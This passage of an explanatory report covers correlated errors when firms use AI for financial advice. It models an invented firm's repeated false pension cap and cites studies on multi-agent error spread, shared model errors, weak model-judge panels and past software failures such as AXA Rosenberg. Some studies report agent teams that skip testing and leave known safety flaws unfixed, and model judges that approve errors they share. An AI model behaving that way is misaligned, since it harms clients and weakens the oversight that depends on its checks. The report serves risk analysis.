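The same can happen among agents. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes how one agent's unsupported claim can become a false consensus as others repeat and endorse it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives two reasons why such agreement is weak evidence: agents that share a model or a prompt can make correlated errors (errors that tend to occur together), and agents tend to shift toward the answer others seem to favour. Both problems can weaken a model judge, a language model that checks another model's output.

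### The chance of at least one error

The earlier calculation for a ten-step task has a general form. If each of k independent steps goes wrong with probability e, the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − e)^k

If each step in a workflow has a 1% chance of error, independent of the other steps, the chance of at least one error in 20 steps is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. For a six-step workflow, it is about 6%.

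*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) states the assumptions behind this kind of calculation: errors are independent, and the whole task fails if even one survives to the end. It also considers a central coordinator that catches a share d of the errors, so that e(1 − d) replaces e in the formula. A coordinator that catches three quarters of the errors would reduce the 18% to about 5%.

The formula is unreliable when steps depend on one another. Suppose all 20 steps rely on a single rule, which is wrong 1% of the time, and nothing else can go wrong. The chance of an error is then 1%, far below the 18% the formula gives, but when an error happens, all 20 steps are wrong and consistent with one another.

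Nor does the formula distinguish random slips from a repeated error. An 18% chance means about 36 faulty plans in 200 either way.

If later steps correct some errors, the formula overstates the risk. Experiments disagree on how often that happens.

### Whether later steps correct an error or spread it

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) found that hallucinations mostly fade as an answer passes from one AI agent to the next. The study ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three. The first agent answered a question, and each later agent, which could see the question and all earlier answers, wrote a new version. The questions covered ten general subjects, such as photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. In the three-agent chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the third. Factual accuracy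 fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

The score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is worse. The researchers' software splits each answer into single claims and rates each claim in two ways. One way compares it with a set of verified facts:

rule-based score = [(1 − s) + λψ] / (1 + λ)

Here s is the claim's similarity to the nearest verified fact, ψ is its similarity to known patterns of hallucination, and λ sets how much ψ counts. The other rating is a model judge's estimate of how likely the claim is to be a hallucination. The final score is a weighted average of the two ratings, averaged over all the claims. The rule-based rating gets more weight when the verified facts match the answer well.

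Such a score could miss an error like the firm's. It depends more on whether two sentences are about the same thing than on whether they agree, so "the cap is £60,000" and "the cap is £10,000" would probably score as nearly identical. The model judge would have to detect the difference.

The score can also fall because an agent deletes a claim without correcting it. Jamshidi and colleagues followed individual claims from one agent to the next:

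| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| The next agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| The hallucination stayed | 21.3% |
| The hallucination became weaker | 19.4% |
| The next agent deleted the claim | 11.4% |
| The hallucination became worse | 7.3% |
| The next agent spoiled or needlessly removed a true claim | 3.8% |
| The claim changed in some other way | 1.6% |

Deletions and spoiled claims help explain why accuracy fell along with the hallucination score.

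In the main runs, the effect of an agent's position can't be separated from the effect of its model. LLaMA-3-70B's average score across the study matches the final score of the three-agent chains to six decimal places, and GPT-5.3's matches the average for the first position. GPT-5.3 apparently always went first and LLaMA always third, so part of the fall may only mean that LLaMA does better on this measure. A separate comparison of six orders helps a little to distinguish the two effects. Chains ending with LLaMA scored 0.263 and 0.271, and those ending with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338. All four are below GPT-5.3's 0.418 in first position, which suggests that rewriting reduces the score somewhat whichever model goes last.

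The part of the design most relevant to a repeated error is a set of chains with known false claims inserted early, to measure whether later agents correct, keep or amplify them. The paper describes this experiment but reports no separate results for it. Its main results therefore concern errors the models made themselves, and an agent may treat a false rule from outside differently.

Xie and colleagues planted an error in six common software frameworks for making several agents work together. In each, they put one plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's standing instructions, then counted the agents that repeated it or relied on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually repeated the notice or relied on it, and some of these frameworks included a reviewer.

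How far an error spread depended on where it entered. In two frameworks with a central manager agent, an error planted in the manager reached 100% of the agents. The same error planted in a single worker agent reached 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other. A firm's shared prompt is more like the manager, since everything passes through it.

Correcting the error later also left more work to undo. When Xie and colleagues intervened at the second step, the agents had produced an average of one round of work containing the error, compared with 3.9 rounds by the sixth step.

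*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger figure for amplification. It compares single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, and reports error amplification of 17.2 times for agents that work independently and 4.4 times for teams with a central coordinator. The figure estimates how much extra computation coordination failures cause, not how many more mistakes a team makes. On finished tasks, the independent teams failed 63.0% of the time, about 1.2 times the single agents' rate of 53.4%.

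Kim and colleagues also found that some teams reduce errors. Where a coordinator cross-checked the work, or agents challenged one another's answers, factual errors fell by 22.7% on average and by 31.4% on financial analysis. Independent agents, whose answers the software joined together, made 4.6% more errors than a single agent. Financial analysis suits a team because agents can study company filings and news separately, and a coordinator can then compare their findings. On a planning task from the game Minecraft, where each move depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. Like the planning task, the advice workflow has steps that depend on earlier ones, since the letter depends on the calculation and the calculation depends on the rule.

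The choice of model also matters. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) gave groups of agents false testimony. DeepSeek-v4-pro's errors were concentrated on the planted false answer, while Grok-4.5 more often answered "unknown" and the group failed to agree. A firm would much prefer the second outcome, because someone can see the failure to agree and look into it.

Differences in design explain much of the conflict. Jamshidi and colleagues studied slips on well-documented subjects, which the next model could often correct from its own training. Xie and colleagues put a plausible error into an agent's instructions, which developers train models to follow. The false pension cap is closer to the second case because it is a plausible rule from a shared source, and every later step relies on the same model and the same store. Another rewriting step would probably remove some random slips but leave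 the false cap in place.

### Agents in teams check less

Dividing the work can also reduce checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000, but no solution could do both.

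Software from teams usually caught a smaller share of the sepsis cases. Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, had the largest gap, at 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the other two models. On a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A firm therefore cannot assume that a stronger model, or one that did well on another task, will work safely in a team.

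Records of the agents' work suggest a reason. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software on real data or to discover that it would miss patients. Teams that did discover this were less likely to try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, though the link was weaker for the news recommender. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders in emergencies. Each agent tended to stay within its own part of the work, even when it found a problem it would have fixed if working alone.

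The most reliable way to close the gap was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write a safety requirements document before dividing up the work. Neither a group chat nor having agents review one another's work closed the gap reliably.

These experiments used only Claude models and measured how agents traded safety against other goals, so they do not show how well a team catches a false fact. But the firm divides its work in a similar way. One step finds the rule, another does the calculation and a third writes the letter, and none is assigned to check whether the finished plan suits someone who has already drawn on her pension. The firm could have one agent or person check each finished plan against the client's original data and the official rule. A requirements document could help too, but someone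 would have to check it first, because a false cap in it would reach every agent.

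## How repetition changes the size of the harm

The invented firm sends out 200 plans a week, and 3% of them contain the false pension cap. If nobody notices for 26 weeks, the number of clients who receive it is

plans per week × share affected × weeks undetected = 200 × 3% × 26 = 156

If the 156 clients lose £1,200 each on average, the total loss is £187,200. Few would lose exactly £1,200. The average would be £1,200 if one client in five overpaid as much as the 58-year-old, who would owe £6,000 a year, and the other four stayed within the cap.

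### What each week of delay costs

Halving any of these numbers halves the loss, but the firm has little control over most of them. Its clients' circumstances determine the share affected, and tax law determines most of what each affected client loses. The detection delay depends on the firm's own checks, and each extra week adds six affected clients and £7,200 in losses.

| Weeks before discovery | Clients affected | Loss at £1,200 each |
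|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | £7,200 |
| 4 | 24 | £28,800 |
| 26 | 156 | £187,200 |
| 50 | 300 | £360,000 |

The count stops rising after 50 weeks, because by then all 10,000 clients have had a plan and all 300 to whom the rule applies have the false cap. After that, the annual reviews repeat it to the same people.

Once the firm finds the false cap, it can keep it out of every later plan, so the total harm depends heavily on when the firm finds it.

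The table counts each client's loss once, but some losses build up until the firm corrects them. Imagine that each affected client loses £1,200 a year, spread evenly at about £23 a week, from the day the letter arrives. The first client has then been losing money for the whole delay and the last for almost none of it, so the average client has been losing money for half of it:

total loss = ½ × new clients per week × weekly loss per client × weeks²

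After 13 weeks the total is £11,700. After 26 weeks it is £46,800, four times as much, because twice as many clients have been losing money for twice as long on average.

### How one client's loss grows

A loss L from a pension grows to L × (1 + g)^y after y years at an annual growth rate g, so £1,000 missing today becomes £2,653 after 20 years at 5%, or £1,806 at 3%. With 2% annual inflation, the £2,653 would buy only what about £1,790 buys now.

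The same mistake therefore costs a younger client more. For the 58-year-old, who plans to retire in nine years, a missing £1,000 would have grown to £1,551 by retirement at 5% a year. For a 30-year-old with the same retirement age, it would have grown to about £6,080.

If the false statement stays in the file, it can cause a new loss every year. If a client's pension grows at 5% a year and they pay in £1,000 too little at the end of each year for 20 years, they end up £33,066 short, of which £13,066 is lost growth. Late compensation has to cover this growth too. If the £187,200 had all come out of pensions growing at the same rate, a firm that paid it back five years later would owe about £239,000.

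### Why the average hides the risk

These sums start from an error that has already happened, but a firm deciding whether to adopt a tool has to consider possible errors. Suppose it has n = 10,000 clients, each with a probability p = 1% of receiving harmful advice in a given year. The expected number harmed is np = 100, whether or not the errors are related.

The range of likely outcomes, however, depends on the correlation ρ (rho) between any two clients' errors. It is 0 if an error in one client's advice makes an error in the other's no more likely, and 1 if both clients always have the error or neither does. Each client contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of the number harmed. Each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of clients adds ρp(1 − p). The variance is therefore

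np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Its square root, the standard deviation, gives a typical distance between the actual number and the average.

| Correlation ρ | Expected number harmed | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 223 |
| 1 | 100 | 995 |

At ρ = 0, the number of clients harmed is between about 80 and 120 in 95% of years. A firm that sets aside £150,000 can pay 125 clients £1,200 each, which will nearly always be enough. At ρ = 1, the average is still 100 clients a year, but there is a 99% chance that no client is harmed and a 1% chance that all 10,000 are. The firm would usually need nothing, but in about one year in a hundred it would need £12 million.

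A good record is also weaker evidence that a tool is reliable when its errors are correlated. At ρ = 1, the firm has a 90% chance of going ten years without harming a client, even though its tool harms as many clients on average as one that harms about 100 every year.

Most firms would fall between these extremes. Suppose that advice depends on 100 rules, each of which matters to 100 clients, and that the tool has a 1% chance of getting each rule wrong. An error in one rule harms all 100 of its clients, but errors in different rules are independent. The average correlation across all pairs of clients is only about 0.01, yet the standard deviation of the number of clients harmed is already 100. In 37% of years, no rule is wrong. In 26% of years, at least two rules are wrong and at least 200 clients are harmed.

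Errors about different rules may not be independent. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for links between a model's errors on different test questions. Within one model, answers drawn independently showed no detectable links. Links appeared when all the questions in one pass shared either a prompt with the same worked examples or the same random seed, the number that starts the software's random draws. A firm's standing prompt could have a similar effect and make errors about unrelated rules more likely to occur together.

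Taking on more clients does not remove the risk. The statistician Leslie Kish's formula for the effective number of independent cases is n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ], where n is the number of clients and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With ρ = 0.05, it gives about 20 for both 10,000 clients and a million. In relative terms, the firm's results are as uncertain as if it had 20 unrelated clients.

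### When many firms rely on one model

The same formulas work with firms in place of clients. If 20 firms like the invented one use the same model, and it gives the ordinary cap in all of them, 3,120 clients will have received the false figure after 26 weeks. At £1,200 each, they lose about £3.7 million in total. A client who suspects a mistake and asks a second firm may well get the same false figure.

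Firms with separate tools can have this problem too if the tools learned from the same data. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, study mathematically how likely it is that several models trained on one dataset all get the same person wrong. One cause is a gap in the data. If one person in 1,000 has an unusual kind of pension, a random dataset of 1,000 people has about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of including nobody with that pension. Every model trained on it may then make the same mistake. With 5,000 people, the chance falls to 0.7%.

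Other errors come from random choices during training, and a second model trained on the same data may avoid them. The theory covers simple yes-or-no classifiers, so it does not show how often language models fail together.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this directly in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using three datasets. The first, from a public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, held 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. The second, from Stanford's HELM leaderboard, held 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions. For the third, they had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions, and labelled 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand.

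Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers therefore looked only at cases where both models were wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong option. HELM questions have three wrong options, so random choices among them would match 33% of the time. The average pair of models matched 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which lowers the chance rate to 12.7%, but the average pair matched 42.3% of the time. Every pair on Hugging Face and nearly every pair on HELM matched more often than chance.

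For the CVs, the researchers compared how far each model's ratings differed from the human ones, and these differences were also strongly correlated.

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, chose the same wrong answer more often. More accurate models also did this more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

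Better models can share fewer errors in total even when a larger fraction of their errors match. If two weak models are each wrong on 30% of questions and give the same wrong answer on half of those, they share an error on 15% of all questions. If two stronger models are each wrong on 10% and give the same wrong answer on 70% of those, they share an error on 7%. But when a strong model makes a mistake, another strong model is less likely to expose it.

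Kim and colleagues also tested how this affects model judges. They treated one model's answers as correct and used them to mark the others. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. In the invented firm, a judge that made the same error about the £60,000 cap would approve all six faulty plans every week.

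In a simulated job market, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked people at random, only 0.75^20, or 0.3%, would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those people may have been poor candidates for every job, but the result shows that a second or third opinion may add little when the firms' models rank applicants similarly.

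### Whether newer models still share errors

The newest models in that study, which included GPT-4o mini and an October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet, are now old. Research from 2026 suggests that shared errors persist in newer models, though the amount varies by task.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%, every model was wrong. A statistical model fitted to the correlation between each pair of models predicted that they would all fail on only 2.3%. With so few problems, the true rate is uncertain (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). Models that fail on the same problem may still give different wrong answers. On 12.7% of graduate-level science questions, every model failed when it had to write out an answer instead of choosing an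 option.

The prediction was too low because correlations between pairs do not determine how often a whole group fails. Take three models and four equally common kinds of question:

| Kind of question | Models that fail, first case | Models that fail, second case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | A and B |
| 2 | A | A and C |
| 3 | B | B and C |
| 4 | C | None |

Two groups of three AI models can have the same individual and pairwise failure rates but differ in how often all three models fail together. In both groups, each model fails on half of the questions and each pair fails together on a quarter. All three fail together on a quarter of the questions in the first group and on none in the second. Chen compares the problem to bundles of loans, where similar calculations can understate the chance that many borrowers default at once. A regulator who knew how similar each pair of firms' tools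 was could still underestimate the chance that all of them were wrong about one rule.

Legal questions are closer to pension rules than mathematical ones are. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. It attributes this to shared misconceptions, often about an option that looks right. The ordinary pension cap also looks right, because it is correct for most people.

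Some errors are much less widely shared. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) looked at invented names in code in the programming language Rust. Of the invented modules, which are named parts of a package, 55% came from more than one model, compared with only 25% of the other inventions. The study suggests that invented modules come from gaps in training data that several models share, while the other inventions depend more on the particular model and context. Similarly, Tan and colleagues found that one model's consistent errors seldom recurred in another developer's model.

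If a test's answer key is wrong, models that answer correctly will seem to share a mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 difficult science questions and found confident errors that both shared. But there were only 12 shared wrong answers, too few for a statistically significant result, and faulty questions could explain some of them.

### How much it helps to mix models

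If models partly share their errors, a firm might combine several and take the majority answer. This helps only when more models give the right answer than make the same mistake. In the Colombian test, at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Choosing models that construct their responses differently can slightly reduce errors when their answers are combined. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used file compression to measure these differences among 38 models, since two texts with a similar structure shrink more when compressed together. They then formed groups of five models that differed as much as possible on this measure. Across ten tests, these groups gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per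 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 given by groups of equally capable models. Tieman and Markou think the gain was modest partly because the available models differ so little.

Panels of model judges have the same limitation. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391. By Kish's formula, the nine judges were therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9/(1 + 8 × 0.391)). At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes (1/0.391). The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time.

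Accuracy may matter more than diversity. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, start from a general formula for the probability that two models both accept a false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that each model accepts a false claim, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 10% of false claims and ρ is 0.36, both accept 4.2% of them. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 but halving the share of false claims each model accepts to 5% reduces it to 2.0%.

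Those two correlations come from the study's tests of 15 models, which used simple classifiers to detect from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. With one kind of classifier, the correlation averaged 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% for same-family pairs to 8.9% for different-family pairs. With another kind of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Buying the checking tool from a different supplier is therefore a weak safeguard if that tool is less accurate.

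### How the choice of baseline changes the result

Estimates of excess agreement depend on how often independent models would agree. The 33% baseline for HELM assumes that models are equally likely to choose each of the three wrong options. But exam writers often include one wrong option that looks right, so even independent models might choose the same one.

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards. Garg had also worked on the original study. They used a method from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. They applied this method to each answer option separately, so that an especially tempting wrong option counted as difficult. Most of the apparent correlation then disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative.

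However, the method estimates difficulty from the models' answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the method classes the question as hard and their agreement as expected. When the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have much in common, almost no correlation remained. The correlation reappeared as they added other companies' models. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any agreement.

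Jo and colleagues could not determine whether the HELM models share errors for reasons other than difficulty. In the Hugging Face data, models with similar patterns of answers tended to come from the same developers and model families, and Jo and colleagues conclude that these models do share some errors for reasons other than difficulty.

The cause of the error makes little difference to a client who was given the wrong pension cap, but it does affect the remedy. If a rule is hard for every model, a second model will probably get it wrong too, so the firm needs to check the official text. If the error comes from one family of models, a model from another family might catch it.

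### Whether AI errors pass into human forecasts

Correlated errors do the most damage if people adopt them. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for evidence of this in forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro first gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites as typical for human forecasters.

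Part of that correlation comes from how error is measured. Error here is the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they worked independently. The figure does not separate shared bias from events that surprised everyone.

Spiro then compared human forecasts from before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, using 179 questions that were open at both times. The forecasts moved toward what the models would later predict, but they also moved toward the true outcome, as forecasts usually do when more information arrives. After allowing for this, Spiro found no significant influence from the models. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so it cannot rule one out.

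Metaculus users also had little reason to copy a chatbot, since their combined forecasts were much more accurate than those of any of the three models. People seeking financial advice often have less financial knowledge than the tool they consult provides, so they may be more likely to follow it.

Spiro also compared the subjects on which people and models were too confident that an event would happen. Before ChatGPT, the two patterns were very similar, with a correlation of 0.87. This suggests that the models may have learned human mistakes from their training text, although the comparison covered only five subjects. If so, an adviser who believes a common misconception could ask a model to check it and get a confident confirmation.

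### The Mills Review on system-wide risk

Mills considers system-level risk the most significant change for the FCA to monitor. The review describes three ways shared AI could cause trouble across the market. A failure, security breach or decline in quality at one model provider could affect every firm that relies on it. Firms with similar models could make the same lending, pricing or investment decisions at the same time. Regulators may not know how many firms depend on one provider until something goes wrong.

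The second risk can make each client's loss larger. A false pension cap costs a client the same amount however many others are told about it. But if thousands of clients get the same mistaken advice to sell a fund or share, their sales can push the price down and increase each client's loss. Firms could also all stop serving the same group of customers, who would then have no other firm to use.

British rules on operational resilience mostly work firm by firm. Each firm identifies its important services and sets limits on how long they can be out of action. Of the five areas of regulation assessed in the Mills review, this is the only one where it finds growing difficulty even when people use AI only as a tool. The rules also suit outages better than false statements. If a model stops working, every firm using it notices within minutes, but a model that gives the wrong pension cap keeps running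 normally, so firms may not notice.

The Treasury can already place critical suppliers under direct oversight by financial regulators. *Report issued by the Mills Review*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, explains that the review recommends the FCA consider asking the government to strengthen this regime. Mills also wants the FCA to use AI to look for patterns across firms that no single firm could see. That could help detect a repeated error, since six odd cases at one firm may look like bad luck, but six at each of 20 firms would not. The review describes these risks as possibilities and does not estimate how likely they are or what they might cost.

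### The case for a shared tool

Human advisers can also share an error. A misleading training course can teach all of a firm's 70 or so advisers the same wrong rule, and the firm then has to retrain each of them. With a shared tool, the firm can change every later plan by correcting one prompt or document, but it still has to tell the clients who already have the false letter.

A shared tool may also make fewer mistakes than advisers working alone. If the advisers would harm 2% of 10,000 clients and the tool 1%, the expected number of clients harmed falls from 200 to 100. Clients are then better off on average with the tool, even if its errors are perfectly correlated and the firm faces a small chance of a disaster.

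The job-market simulation by Kim and colleagues gives some support to this argument. Firms hired the best people when each used one of five recent models from different companies. Those models' decisions were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models, but also more accurate. Among the groups that used AI, firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model. Greater accuracy can therefore make up for some correlation, but the result does not favour everyone using a single model.

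Without AI, many people would have no adviser. The Mills review reports that only 9% of UK consumers use traditional financial advice, and that £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts. Each extra percentage point of interest on that money would be worth £3 billion a year. The review does not show that AI would persuade people to move the money, but the harm from a bad tool has to be weighed against the harm of having no help.

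Whether the tool or the advisers mislead more clients depends largely on how long the tool's error goes undetected. Suppose that, without the tool, the invented firm's advisers would give the wrong cap in one in ten of the plans where it matters, or 0.6 plans a week, and that nobody would ever notice. The tool gives the wrong cap in all six of those plans each week, but the firm finds and corrects the error after 26 weeks. By then the tool has misled 156 clients. The advisers would take five years to mislead as many, and only after that would the tool have done less harm. If the firm found the error after four weeks, the tool would have misled 24 clients, a number the advisers would reach in 40 weeks. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that no new repeated error replaces the old one. Testing real advisers and real tools on the same client files would give better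 numbers.

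## Earlier cases of software errors that reached thousands of people

Long before advice firms used language models, mistakes in conventional software reached thousands of people. These systems followed fixed rules written by programmers, so none of the mistakes was a hallucination. They are still worth studying because regulators, courts and public inquiries have documented them from the first error to the compensation. Two cases come from investment firms and two from public benefits.

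### AXA Rosenberg's missing conversion

AXA Rosenberg managed money for institutions with a computer model that made investment decisions largely without human involvement. *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates such firms, describes how the model worked. One part assessed companies by their earnings and valuation. Another part, the risk model, estimated each share's risks, including "common factor" risks that affect many shares at once, such as trouble in one industry or country. An optimiser weighed these results against each other and recommended a portfolio for each client.

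In April 2007 the firm brought in a new risk model, and two programmers wrote the code that connected it to the optimiser. Some parts of the risk model reported percentages and others reported decimals, so the optimiser had to convert the decimals before comparing the figures. A mistake in the code left some decimals unconverted, so a risk of 5%, reported as 0.05, would count as 0.05%, a hundredth of its true size. As a result, the optimiser gave common factor risks far too little weight and could fill a portfolio with shares from one industry without counting the full risk.

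The firm had tested the new risk model, but nobody independent had checked the programmers' code, according to the law firm Cadwalader's analysis of the case, *Quantitative Investment Models and Compliance Policies and Procedures* (2011). Testing the risk model alone would not have revealed the mistake, which was in the code connecting the model to the rest of the system.

The error affected more than 600 portfolios and cost clients about $217 million, an average of up to about $360,000 per portfolio. Clients complained about poor returns and about having too much money in certain industries, both of which were partly caused by the error. The firm's staff blamed market volatility, which was easy to believe during a financial crisis.

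An employee found the mistake in June 2009 while working on an improved risk model. The new model's results differed unexpectedly from the existing model's, and the employee traced the difference to the missing conversion.

| Delay | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From error to discovery | April 2007 to June 2009 | About 26 months |
| From discovery to correction | June to September 2009 for US-managed portfolios, early November for the last of the others | About 3 to 4 months |
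| From discovery to telling clients | June 2009 to April 2010 | Nearly 10 months |

Better checks on the code could have shortened the 26 months before discovery, but the later delays happened because Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder and chairman, told the employees who knew about the error to keep quiet and leave it in place until the new risk model was ready. The employee who had found it wanted to fix it immediately and asked whether to inform the global chief investment officer, but Rosenberg said no. In October, a director asked about the model's poor performance, and Rosenberg replied that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes. The chief executive learned of the error only in November, when an employee felt compelled to tell him.

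AXA Rosenberg disclosed the error in its investment model to the SEC on 31 March 2010, the day examiners arrived at its offices, and to clients on 15 April. The firm agreed to repay the $217 million in losses and pay a $25 million penalty, according to an SEC press release (2011). Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the industry, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC's order gives one loss figure for the whole period, so it does not show how much of the $217 million resulted from the concealment. The SEC (2012) later described these cases as its first enforcement actions over an error in a quantitative investment model.

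### Betterment's small losses

Betterment is an American robo-adviser, a firm whose software manages clients' investments. Its tax-loss harvesting service sells a fund that has fallen in value and buys a similar one, so the client can set the loss against taxable gains while holding much the same investments. The SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023) found that problems with this service cost more than 25,000 accounts about $4 million in potential tax benefits, though coding errors caused less than half of that loss.

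| Problem | Period | Accounts or clients that lost out | Lost tax benefits | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans every other day, described as daily | January 2016 to April 2019 | About 25,000 | $1.9 million | About $76 |
| Undisclosed limits on accounts with several portfolio strategies | September 2017 to January 2019 | At least 3,200 | $1.0 million | About $310 |
| Two coding errors | November 2015 to January 2019 | At least 700 | $1.1 million | About $1,570 |

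Betterment deliberately changed the scanning schedule because of constraints on its trading volume, and the software worked as intended. But its website and emails still told clients that the service scanned accounts daily. The firm did not require anyone to check these texts when an engineer changed the software. It introduced a policy requiring such a check in 2017, but some of the false descriptions remained until 2019. An advice firm could make the same mistake by updating its tool's rules and leaving an old template in use.

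The limits on mixed accounts were also deliberate. US tax law disallows a loss if the investor buys a substantially identical security within 30 days. In an account that combined Betterment's own portfolio with another manager's, selling a fund in one and buying it in the other could trigger this rule. Betterment reasonably blocked some sales to prevent this, but it did not tell clients that combining portfolios could reduce their tax benefits.

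The coding errors turned the service off for clients who had turned it on. One affected more than 600 joint trust accounts, starting in November 2015. The other, starting in April 2016, stopped two client databases from working together properly for at least 150 accounts. Of these 760 or so accounts, at least 700 lost money. The errors were hard to see because a client would have had to notice missing sales, rather than a false statement or a bad trade.

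Betterment learned of both errors because people outside the company asked questions. A client's question led it to the joint trust error in June 2018, after 31 months, and an investment adviser's question led it to the database error in January 2019, after 33 months. Betterment might have found the database error in June 2018 if it had searched for every account on which the service should have been running but wasn't. That search would have been difficult for the period before October 2017, when the firm did not keep accurate records of who had chosen the service.

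Betterment's first attempts to compensate clients were incomplete. It did not tell other joint trust clients about the error in their accounts because it wrongly concluded that the error had done no harm. For the database error, it paid some clients about $28,600 for 2018 but nothing for the previous two years. It also credited about $9,000 to the outside adviser's clients for the undisclosed limits, but gave nothing to other clients with the same problem. Four years later, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, Betterment agreed to pay a $9 million penalty, which the SEC (2023) said would go to affected clients.

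Most clients lost little. Betterment expected the median payout to be under $100, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Betterment to Pay $9M SEC Fine for Tax Loss Harvesting Misstatements* (2023). A $76 loss over 39 months is about $23 a year, which few clients would notice or investigate. The total was large, but no one could see that without adding up the losses across thousands of accounts. The median also doesn't reflect the larger losses from the coding errors, which affected fewer than 3% as many accounts as the scanning change but caused more than a quarter of the total loss.

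### Robodebt's averaging rule

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme called Robodebt to reclaim benefits it believed it had overpaid. The scheme applied a faulty rule to hundreds of thousands of people. According to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*, officials had hoped to use AI, but government data scientists warned that the data might not be good enough, so the scheme used fixed rules instead.

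A Royal Commission, a type of public inquiry, reported on the Robodebt scheme in July 2023. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, a post on the law blog barnoldlaw (2023), reprints much of the report's overview. The software compared the income people had declared each fortnight with what their employers had reported to the tax office, often as one total for the year. If a person did not explain a difference between the two, the software divided the employer's total equally among the fortnights. It recorded an overpayment wherever this average was more than the person could earn and still receive the full benefit.

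For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and be out of work for the other half, when she claims benefit and truthfully declares no income. Her pay for the year would be 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 over all 26 fortnights. The software would therefore show A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing, and the government would demand that she repay benefit.

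Her declarations, the tax record and the arithmetic are all correct. The mistake is assuming that she earned the same amount every fortnight, when by law her benefit depended on what she earned in each one. Some people confirmed online that their annual total was right, as requested in the letter, but nobody warned them that the software would then average it.

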